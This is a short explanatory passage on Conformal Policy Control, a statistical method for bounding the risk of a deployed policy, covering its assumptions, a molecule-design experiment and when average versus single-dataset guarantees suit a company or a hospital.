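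*Conformal Policy Control* requires losses with an upper limit, an environment that doesn't change, and a policy already known to be safe. Its proof also assumes that the losses are smooth and that replacing one data point doesn't change the chosen cap much. Its experiments suggest that some caution can improve results. In one experiment, a program that designed biological molecules got better results under a moderate limit on designs that would be impossible to make, because it wasted fewer trials on them.

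The weaker guarantee, which holds on average over data sets, suits a company that calibrates hundreds of separate policies, because its overall results will be close to that average. A hospital that calibrates one dosing policy and uses it for years depends on a single data set, so it is worth losing some reward to limit the chance that this policy is unsafe.
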